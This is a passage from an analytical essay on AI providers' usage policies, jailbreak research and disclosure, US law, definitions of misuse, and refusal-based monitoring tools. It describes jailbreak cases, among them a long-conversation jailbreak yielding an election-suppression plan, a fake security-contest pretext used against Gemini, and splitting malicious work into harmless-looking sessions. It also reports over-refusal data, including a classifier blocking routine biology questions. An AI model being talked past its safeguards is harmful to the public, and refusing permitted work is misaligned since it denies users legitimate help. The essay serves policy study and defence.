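Journalists can fall under the ban too. Shortly before the US midterms, the publication *Transformer* jailbroke Opus 4.6 through a long conversation for *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The model produced an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting, with 135 fake TikTok personas and another 3,000 accounts to flood comment sections. This was plainly a matter of public interest, but Anthropic's exception for journalism is in its surveillance rules, and its ban on bypassing guardrails has no such exception. An investigation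 of this kind therefore breaks the current policy unless it is authorised beforehand, and a reporter who asked for authorisation would alert the company to the story.

Providers can reply that a strict rule need not mean strict enforcement. Anthropic's policy includes a warning as one possible response. Google may first write to a developer to ask about the use, and both Google and OpenAI let users appeal. This reply works fairly well for curious people and for users whose requests were mistakenly refused, because a provider has little reason to pursue them once it understands what they were doing.

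It works much less well for researchers. The company whose product they are testing decides whether to be lenient, and its decisions are hard to predict because, as Klyman found, companies rarely disclose their enforcement. Testers also can't count on failure as a defence, since OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* includes attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses it may prohibit. Anthropic's 2024 wording seems a better compromise, because it covered only people who sought harmful output. But it would not have protected *Transformer*, whose test consisted of seeking harmful output, so research needs its own exception.

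### Permission to test

Some researchers want permission to use an AI system to look for weaknesses in other software, and others to attack the AI system's own safeguards.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a section on malicious computer and network activity, which took effect that September, and said the company would continue to support finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. Anthropic has since added the Cyber Verification Program, through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards. It has a similar programme for the life sciences. The 2024 policy had no such programmes, only a reference to uses that Anthropic had approved.

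The proper solution for the bank is to have its security team apply. If Anthropic accepts, the classifiers should interfere with the programmer's work less often. Smaller organizations and independent researchers may find it harder to show that they qualify, and a programmer who needs an answer this afternoon can't wait for a decision.

Verification doesn't by itself authorise anyone to jailbreak Claude. A tester may have a bank's consent to attack its network and Anthropic's consent to use Claude for the job. But Claude's safeguards belong to Anthropic, and the ban on bypassing them without authorisation still applies.

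People who want to attack safeguards can join a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to attack a particular system and pays them for flaws they report. The company's terms then give them the authorisation its usage policy requires. Anthropic runs such a programme through HackerOne. CNAS notes that developers also let government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release.

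CNAS reports that by January 2026, after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences, invited testers had found no universal jailbreak, though they had found narrower ones. The following month the UK institute developed a new attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Closed models had previously been hard to jailbreak because attackers couldn't inspect their internal parameters.

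The weakness of these arrangements is that the company decides who may test, what they may look for and which findings earn money. A bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological weapons does not permit anyone to study election manipulation. A company could also drop a tester whose results embarrassed it.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' usage policies, and the way companies enforced them, discouraged independent researchers, some of whom feared lawsuits or losing their accounts. They proposed a safe harbor for these researchers and argued that companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because the companies chose the participants.

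The proposal was for a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, because researchers can't test a commercial model without an account, even if they are safe from lawsuits. Independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals, to keep the company from picking only friendly researchers.

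Vetting people beforehand removes most of the risk that criminals would claim to be researchers once caught, and the legal promise would cover only people who had followed the disclosure rules. A harder problem is that a trustworthy researcher can extract the same dangerous instructions as an attacker, so a company may reasonably want to limit what testers elicit and how they store it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies contain no general promise of this kind. Both rely on advance permission, and OpenAI has dropped the research exception it had in 2024. Individual programmes may offer protection in their own terms, but a researcher outside them has less protection under OpenAI's policy now than when Longpre and colleagues wrote.

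### Reporting a jailbreak

Researchers were reporting jailbreaks to providers privately before these rules took their present form. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, whose account of failures in safety training underlies one of the taxonomies described earlier, sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies acknowledged the work. *Jailbroken* (2023) omits the prompts for their strongest attacks, to make misuse harder while the problems remained. A similar study of OpenAI's models would now appear to count as unsolicited safety testing unless the researchers had been invited, however careful they were about publication.

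Jailbreaks that work on many systems need a different arrangement, since no single company can fix every affected system. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and others, 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. CNAS later proposed a central place in the United States for reporting jailbreaks.

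The CERT Coordination Center coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks in 2025, but the companies it notified had unequal time to respond. David Kuszmar had reported the first, which he named "Inception", and Jacob Liddle the second. The center notified five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published on April 25, 50 days after notifying Anthropic and 17 days after notifying X.

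The CERT Coordination Center wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services, but its list of responses contains a statement only from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. According to the list, the center had received no statement from the other six companies, including Anthropic. A company may fix a flaw without replying to the person who reported it, but then nobody outside the company can tell whether it has done so.

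A dispute about Inception resurfaced on December 5, 2026. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, reported a security researcher's claim that Anthropic had not answered his messages. In July, he had described seven jailbreaks with collaborators from SEI CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group behind the coordination center. Claude was vulnerable to two of them, and Anthropic marked his reports "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic went public, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude.

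The Greek site links the claim to an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. AInauten, a news site about AI, gives the article's title as *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* and identifies the researcher as Dave Kuszmar. The complaint rests on his own account. If he is right about the prompts, the label "resolved" was wrong or had become outdated, perhaps because a later model lost a protection that an earlier one had. Providers could reduce such disputes by telling people who report jailbreaks which models have been fixed and by retesting old jailbreaks on each new model they release.

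### What US law adds

Breaking a usage policy is ordinarily a matter of contract. In the United States, if it also amounts to unauthorised access to a computer, it is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and can lead to private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not merely by having an improper purpose for using parts they are allowed to enter.

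That decision favours testers who have valid accounts, since they only type into a service that the provider has opened to them. But the court left open whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can. A provider might also argue that a safety classifier is such a barrier.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. The department defined such research as work on security flaws, so the policy may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives biased answers.

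The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, forbids breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered exempting research on bias and other flaws in generative AI, but recommended against it. The office attributed the researchers' difficulties to the providers' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. For a tester with a valid account, losing that account is probably a more immediate danger than a copyright claim, which makes the technical half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal important.

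In December 2024, Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia, and it later named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' leaked credentials and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft alleges that the group then altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making prohibited images such as sexual pictures of celebrities without their consent.

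Microsoft relied on computer-fraud, copyright and racketeering law, among other grounds, and obtained a court order that let it seize a website central to the operation. Its case included the group's alleged circumvention of safeguards, but also the use of other people's credentials and the sale of access. Microsoft's unauthorised-access claim would have been strong even if the buyers had made only harmless images. A researcher who tests a chatbot from a paid account and reports the result to its provider may break the same kind of usage policy, but has not taken over anyone's account or sold anything.

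## When an attempt counts as misuse

People who call a jailbreak attempt "misuse" may be judging the content the user asked for, the technique the user tried, the user's purpose, or the outcome. These four tests often give different results.

In November 2025, Google described an attacker who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in a computer system that someone had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a security contest. The attacker wanted the same content for the same purpose both times and changed only the technique. A ban on helping attackers would cover both messages, but a ban on circumvention would cover only the second.

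Lists of forbidden uses often mix types of content or use with techniques. *Unified Usage Policy*, a comparison of rules from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, sorts them into 17 categories. Most cover a type of content or use, such as malicious software or political campaigning, but "safety filter bypass" is a technique. Jailbreaking a chatbot to write malware therefore falls into two categories, while jailbreaking it to get a rude limerick may count only as safety filter bypass.

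Marchal, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Google, combine the tests in a single definition in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024). They define misuse as either the deliberate use of AI tools for actions that may cause harm or any attack on the AI systems themselves. Under the second part, a university team that jailbreaks a model to study its weaknesses has misused it, even if no one could be harmed.

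### Circumvention and purpose

Technique and purpose are the two tests that people most often confuse. Each of the four combinations occurs in practice:

| | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **No circumvention** | Someone asks ChatGPT whether a message is a scam | Scammers ask ChatGPT to translate messages to their victims |
| **Circumvention** | Testers at the security firm Mindgard get past ChatGPT's image safeguards and tell OpenAI | An attacker invents a contest to get Gemini's help with a compromised system |

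The two users in the top row might paste in exactly the same message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimated that people were using ChatGPT up to three times more often to identify scams than to carry them out. A filter that blocked any text resembling a scam could therefore stop more potential victims than scammers.

The scammers in the table posed as law firms that could recover money people had lost to fraud. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), they used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. The scammers' messages suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. A translation request would look harmless without the surrounding conversation. Users seldom state their purpose outright, though some members of another scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and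 gave their occupation as "scammer".

Whether the Mindgard testers count as misusers depends on the definition of misuse. If it means breaking the provider's rules, they do, unless OpenAI had invited the test. They also do under Marchal and colleagues' definition. If it means trying to cause harm, they don't, and only the right-hand column counts as misuse.

It can also be unclear whose purpose matters. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian influence operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently had no idea who was behind it and did their research in good faith. If one of them had asked a chatbot for help with that research, the employee's purpose would have been harmless even though the person who set the task had a harmful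 one.

### Four classes of cybersecurity request

In mid-2026, Anthropic published four classes of cybersecurity request to explain what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The classes show how much a provider can decide by looking mainly at a request's content.

| Class | Why Anthropic puts requests here | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | They help attackers far more than defenders | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
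| High-risk dual use | Attackers and professional testers do the same things | Breaking into a network, writing code that exploits a weakness, testing industrial controls | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | They tend toward defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
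| Benign | They offer little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing security patches, studying logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the top class, such as evading security software, but prohibits them because they are so common in real attacks. The line between benign and prohibited work can also be narrow, since debugging malware is prohibited even though taking it apart is benign.

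In one week, the bank programmer from the earlier example could make requests that fall into three of the four classes, all for the same purpose. Fixing a known hole in the bank's code is benign. Looking for holes that other models could also find is low-risk dual use. But Anthropic puts security assessments of payment systems and interbank messaging in the high-risk class, so the same search could move up a class if the code handles transfers.

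A request's classification can also change because of what other models can do. Once other widely available models can find a weakness, a request to search for it drops from high-risk to low-risk.

The classes cover only part of what a criminal might want. These classifiers do not cover fraud unless it involves malware or has some other connection to hacking, so the fake law firms' translations would have been outside their scope.

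### Who is asking, and with whose permission

Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk class differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Context can also change the right response in the low-risk class. A prompt rarely proves who the user is or what they are authorised to do, because anyone can type that they have permission. Google saw attackers pose as security researchers and as students in contests, and real researchers and students would describe themselves in much the same words.

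Asking for proof is of limited help because proof can be forged. The fake law firms had ChatGPT produce a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Even a genuine professional record may not show that a request is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a data thief who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the thief had also broken into and extorted.

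An account may not belong to the person using it. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month, using Claude only through stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The hacktivist rotated the keys to blend in with their owners' ordinary traffic. Anyone who judged these requests by account would have blamed the keys' owners.

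A contract with the system's owner, a verified identity or a pattern of behaviour over weeks is usually better evidence than the prompt itself. Anthropic can't check whether the bank assigned the programmer to the task unless the bank tells it.

Sometimes the purpose of an attempt remains unclear even after an investigation. Anthropic's September report includes five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. One case began when a classifier blocked help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that civilians would do the work, but at a military institute. Similar research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus.

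Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names. Although it did not know whether anyone meant to build a weapon, it could show that users had broken its rules by evading its regional restrictions. The platform behind the grant application, which served dozens of researchers, disguised where its traffic came from and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts.

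The scientists may not have known the purpose of their work either. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Even an honest answer from one of them about an experiment's purpose would have been misleading.

### How much harmful use needs a jailbreak

If most people who do harm with AI never circumvent a safeguard, a search for jailbreak attempts will miss most of them. In the best early count, Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases of misuse, which they define broadly, from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited what the tools could already do, for instance to imitate a politician's voice or run fake social media accounts.

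Jailbreaking came up four times in the study, always in research. The study found only two attacks on AI systems outside research, and neither was a jailbreak. One involved a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to disrupt models trained on those pictures without permission. In the other, developers adapted an existing model into a chatbot without restrictions.

The researchers acknowledge that these counts may be too low, because jailbreaks can happen without publicity. A journalist who hears a fake recording of a politician doesn't see the prompts used to make it. The cases are also old, and models then could do far less for a hacker than those of 2026.

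Providers can see the prompts, but they haven't reported what proportion of threat activity involves ambiguous requests. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote, without giving a percentage, that "a meaningful share" fell into a grey zone of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating text or modifying code. It also said that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests in the cyber operations it described.

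In one of those operations, Russian-speaking criminals asked ChatGPT to write malware, and it refused. They then asked for pieces of code that fall in the grey zone because they also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave them anything they couldn't have found in public sources.

The *June 2026 Threat Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a covert influence operation that used ChatGPT to write social media content. The operation also used it to extract usernames, remove links and format data for spreadsheets, tasks an office assistant might do.

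Deception mattered more in some of the serious hacking cases. The attacker who invented a contest for Gemini kept using the story for several weeks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it believed was state-sponsored. The attackers posed as security testers to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into targets around the world. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100. Claude had stolen credentials and exploited weaknesses with human input at only a few key moments.

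The same analysis covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Anthropic rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. The rise shows that the users Anthropic caught were becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't show whether they were jailbreaking more, because Anthropic did not report how many had to get past a safeguard.

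The proportion also depends on how one counts users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's September report describes an Iranian actor who did this while building malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious direct requests, but its safeguards were less effective when the actor spread the work over smaller sessions.

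Splitting a task to hide its purpose seems to be circumvention, because the user does it to defeat a safeguard. It is less clearly a jailbreak, since a provider may be willing to supply each part to anyone who asks. Programmers also routinely divide large projects into small tasks. If splitting doesn't count as a jailbreak, most of the harmful use in these reports needed none. Counting it makes jailbreaking much more common, especially in the weapons and malware cases.

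Some users may not need a jailbreak because they can choose a model with weaker safeguards. All the cyber operations in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That could mean the stronger safeguards on those two models worked, attackers didn't try very hard, or Anthropic missed the ones who succeeded.

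Google (2026) said in February that it had not observed direct attacks on leading models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are well-resourced hacking groups that often work for governments. But it had seen frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models. "Direct attacks" presumably excludes false stories like the one about the contest.

One jailbreak can serve many people, as with the attack tool that the hacker Trim built on Claude. Google found that Xanthorox, a service for criminals, also relied on jailbroken commercial models, though its sellers presented it as an independent model.

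All the threat reports are biased because they contain only what a provider detected and chose to publish, so they omit successful jailbreaks that nobody noticed. Anthropic says that its cases are its most notable ones rather than typical misuse. The evidence suggests that much documented harmful use consists of ordinary requests and that deception is more prominent in serious hacking, but it isn't enough to estimate percentages.

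### Violent images from an innocuous prompt

Mindgard's work on ChatGPT is a hard case because the request looked harmless. In June 2026 the BBC reported that the firm's researchers had got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexual pictures by slightly changing a popular joke prompt. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), the pictures included dead women, and researcher Jim Nightingale said they left him in tears.

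A test based on the requested content would not flag the attempt, but one based on technique would, because Mindgard had deliberately changed the prompt to get past the safeguards. The firm's purpose was to expose a flaw, which it had told OpenAI about in May. The resulting picture was the kind that the safeguards should have stopped.

Now suppose someone copied the altered prompt from a friend, expecting a joke, and got the same pictures. That person made the same request but was not trying to circumvent anything. It would be unfair to call this misuse in either sense, but an employer who saw only the pictures could easily make that mistake.

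TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reported that OpenAI had added safeguards, but that the researchers could still get disturbing pictures with small changes. Results were less consistent in the later test on Grok, which repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually work. Grok's terms warn that it may respond with sexual or violent material if users enter suggestive or coarse language, but Mindgard's prompt doesn't fit that description very well.

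A test can do harm even when its purpose is good. In February Mindgard had used another technique to get nude images from ChatGPT and put public figures' faces on them. A tester who does this makes a sexual image of a real person, presumably without consent, even if the tester shows it only to the provider.

### Misuse as a defence in court

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company used the word "misuse" to argue about who was responsible for a death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had released an unsafe product.

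In November 2025, OpenAI responded that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had at least partly caused the harm. It cited terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited self-harm and bypassing protective measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. The family also alleged that ChatGPT itself had shown him how to get past its refusals.

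OpenAI's argument treats misuse as breaking the rules. That seems a poor measure of blame here, because rules about self-harm exist largely to protect the user. It also differs from the usual test in American product liability law, where misuse helps a manufacturer most if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. A company that has written a rule against something has plainly foreseen it. OpenAI can still argue that its warnings and repeated advice to seek help were reasonable precautions, but that argument is about the product's safety, and calling the boy's conduct misuse adds little to it.

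OpenAI made a different argument after a woman sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the case and said that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The dispute is over how much of a user's purpose a provider could have recognised, which depends on the conversations rather than the usage policy.

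### Incidents, hazards and failed attempts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sorts events by outcome. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. This includes harm to people's health, rights or property, to communities or the environment, and to critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

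The OECD's public monitor applies this distinction to news stories. AI writes the explanations, which the OECD does not present as its official view. One entry, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks*, covers a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software and refuses fewer high-risk tasks than usual. The monitor labelled the release a hazard because attackers might misuse the model in future, but the story reported no actual harm.

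A failed attempt to get ransomware from a chatbot is therefore not an incident, however bad the user's intentions. Whether it is a hazard depends on how close it came to causing harm. If the safeguard would have stopped every version of the request, the attempt could hardly have led to harm. If the safeguard stopped this version by luck and the user could try again, it seems right to call the attempt a hazard. A successful jailbreak can also be a hazard rather than an incident, for example when a tester gets dangerous instructions, deletes them and reports the flaw.

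The scammers' translations, on the other hand, would count as an incident if they helped to defraud someone, even though nobody bypassed a safeguard. A harmful malfunction would also count, even if it involved no misuse. The OECD's labels are useful for tracking harm, but an employer can't use them to determine whether a user did anything wrong.

Classifying an attempt as misuse depends partly on learning what happened after the conversation ended. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help editing status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

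## What a refusal tells a provider or employer

Employers seldom learn what happened after a conversation ended, and often have only a log entry with a name, a time and a refusal, like the bank programmer's. A provider can compare that entry with the records of many other customers, but it knows less than the employer about the person and the job. Either may be tempted to treat the refusal as a fact about the user.

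The argument for treating a refusal as evidence that the user intends harm is that most refused requests are risky, and most risky requests come from people who intend harm.

That conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that a refusal makes it somewhat more likely that the user is malicious. This is true whenever malicious users are refused more often than harmless ones, so it doesn't depend on either premise. The strong reading is that a user who is refused is probably malicious, which doesn't follow even if both premises are true. If 60% of refusals fall on risky requests and malicious users make 60% of those requests, only 36% of refusals go to a malicious user's risky request.

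Several companies now offer tools that produce alerts with an employee's name on them, and a security team that receives one will probably act as if the employee attempted misuse.

### Tools that treat refusals as warnings

In March 2026, the security company Tenable announced Model Refusal Detection and described a refusal as a "high-fidelity early warning signal" of prompt injection, malicious employees and hijacked accounts (Tenable, 2026). In security work, a high-fidelity alert is one that is rarely a false alarm.

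Tenable's researchers gave thousands of risky prompts to several models and sorted the refusals by their wording. A "Bold No" is a flat refusal of something plainly dangerous, and an "Empathy" refusal goes to a user who seems distressed. Tenable's product leaves out refusals that reflect only what a model can't do, as when someone asks a text-only model for a video. It combines the rest with an analysis of the user's prompts and any AI agents' actions.

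This removes one source of false alarms, but a safeguard can still cause them by blocking harmless requests. Tenable's research used risky prompts, so it shows how models refuse but not how often they refuse harmless requests from ordinary employees. An employee whose desperate message to a chatbot draws an "Empathy" reply may need help, and an alert about insider threats would send the matter to the wrong people.

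HiddenLayer, another security company, launched a similar feature a year earlier. *Enhancing AI Security with HiddenLayer’s Refusal Detection* (Pearcy, 2025) calls refusal monitoring "an early and high-accuracy warning system". A specialised language model reads the replies, alerts the security team and can block the user. HiddenLayer also encourages deployers to write their own instructions about what the model should refuse. Pearcy's example is a request for a credit card number, which may be innocent or malicious depending on who is asking and whose card it is. A refusal under such a rule could be better evidence of misuse than one from a general safeguard, because the rule can depend on whether the customer has logged in.

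Both descriptions are sellers' claims. Neither company's announcement gives the share of alerts that are false, the share of attacks detected, or any test on everyday employee traffic. Without such figures, a buyer can't tell whether "high-fidelity" means nine in ten alerts are correct or one in fifty.

The third tool, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock LLM Sensitive Content Refusals*, is at least open to inspection. It is a search rule for logs from Bedrock, the Amazon service through which companies use many models. It searches the past day's answers for the phrase "I cannot provide any information about" and lists any user with three or more matches. In its notes, Elastic tells analysts to examine the listed users for signs of malicious intent or of probing the model's boundaries, and to keep the phrases up to date.

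A rule like this misses refusals worded "I can't help with that" and refusals in Spanish. It also misses refusals by a separate classifier, because Elastic's rule matches only answers that the model finished normally, and a classifier refusal on Fable 5 has its own stop reason. Some refusals contain no telltale phrase. Labellers for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted.

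Phrase matching also produces false alarms. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) lists the opening words its researchers treated as refusals, including "no" followed by a comma, which would also match a correct answer to a yes-or-no question. A model may also apologise and then answer in full. Franco found that even a jailbroken answer from Fable 5.1 can open with a refusal, so a phrase rule could record some successful attacks as refusals.

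Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that identifying refusals by their opening phrases can overcount or undercount them. In August 2026 he put 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models, and two AI judges from other companies decided whether each reply was a refusal. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. It undercounted Opus 5's refusals, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because that model refused in a conversational style. An employer relying on phrase matching would conclude that GPT-5 mini refused nearly five times as often as Opus 5, when by the judges' count it refused less than twice as often.

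### Refusals of harmless requests

Even a perfect refusal detector would flag some refusals that were mistakes. Researchers have measured these mistakes, known as over-refusal, since at least 2023, when a benchmark called XSTest collected harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. According to *The Refusal Audit*, an essay on how companies should review refusals, OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical orderings). A model that refused more was therefore more cautious, but not clearly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

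Recent models have almost solved XSTest. They still do badly on later benchmarks, whose harmless prompts look more like dangerous ones:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Refusals written by the model, lowest to highest of six models | Blocked by Opus 5's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% | 1.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 1,319 | 6.2% to 32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 1,187 | 15.2% to 45.2% | 13.0% |
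| HarmBench (harmful) | 191 | 59.7% to 98.4% | 34.6% |

These are Jordan's figures, and they are much higher than an office would see, because the benchmark's harmless prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones. They are still useful for testing the premise that refusals fall mostly on risky requests. Opus 5 distinguished the two kinds of prompt fairly well, declining about 95% of the harmful ones and about 14% of the harmless ones, counting both the model's refusals and the classifier's blocks. Yet just over half of its 1,584 refusals fell on harmless prompts, because there were about ten times as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. Whether refusals fall mostly on risky requests therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as on the safeguards. In an ordinary workplace, harmful requests are even rarer, but so are harmless requests that look this dangerous.

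Half of Opus 5's refusals in this test came from the classifier and half from the model, so the refusal rate for one safeguard alone can be misleading. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that recent Claude models refused between 0% and 1.54% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages. For Fable 5, the rate was 0.01% without a system prompt and 0.59% in Anthropic's app. But Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers it uses in production.

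In June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Opus 4.8 and to Fable 5 as launched, with its classifiers running. Opus 4.8 answered them all. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which asked about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of 15 questions on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but the result leaves little doubt that the classifier routinely blocked high-school biology questions. Each blocked question returned an error message stating that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

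Professional testers had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks set by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing firm, got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The cybersecurity result seems to contradict the outside test, in which the classifier let every computer security question through. This is probably because the outside test used factual questions and Vals AI set practical work, but the two sets of questions differ in too many ways to be sure.

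Anthropic wrote in August that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company improved the classifier. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Dangerous and beneficial work in biology can also look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

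On August 7 Anthropic replaced the classifier with one retrained on rewritten rules, which describe harmless uses in much more detail. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and helps more with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

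If nearly all the fallbacks removed by the change were on harmless requests, and the classifier catches malicious ones as often as before, a biology refusal is now six or seven times stronger as evidence of misuse than it was in July. The change may also have stopped an employee's refusals on August 7 even if the employee behaved the same way as before.

Cybersecurity has moved in the same direction. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 lets all users look for weaknesses in source code, but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source. The bank programmer's request would probably go through on the newer model. Fable 5.1 also blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early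 tests, and Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as before. A refusal log that doesn't record the model and the date therefore mixes strong evidence of misuse with much weaker evidence.

### Who draws refusals

The argument's other premise is that risky requests come mostly from malicious users. The providers' threat reports described earlier don't give the share of risky requests that came from such users, so nobody outside the companies can check this directly. Testers send many risky requests. Two firms Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards sent it more than 13,000 requests between them. Employees who ask how an attack works are often responsible for stopping it.

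There is no direct count of refusals by profession, but the subjects that draw refusals give a good idea of who receives them. Biologists, chemists, doctors and security specialists received many from Fable 5 at launch, while accountants and copywriters probably received few. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Two laboratories that do the same work could therefore have very different refusal logs simply because only one of them had applied.

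Anthropic's misuse cases included working scientists, so someone's profession doesn't rule out misuse. But a raw count of refusals would put virologists at the top of an insider-threat list because of their subject. It makes more sense to compare a virologist's refusal count with those of other virologists who use the same model.

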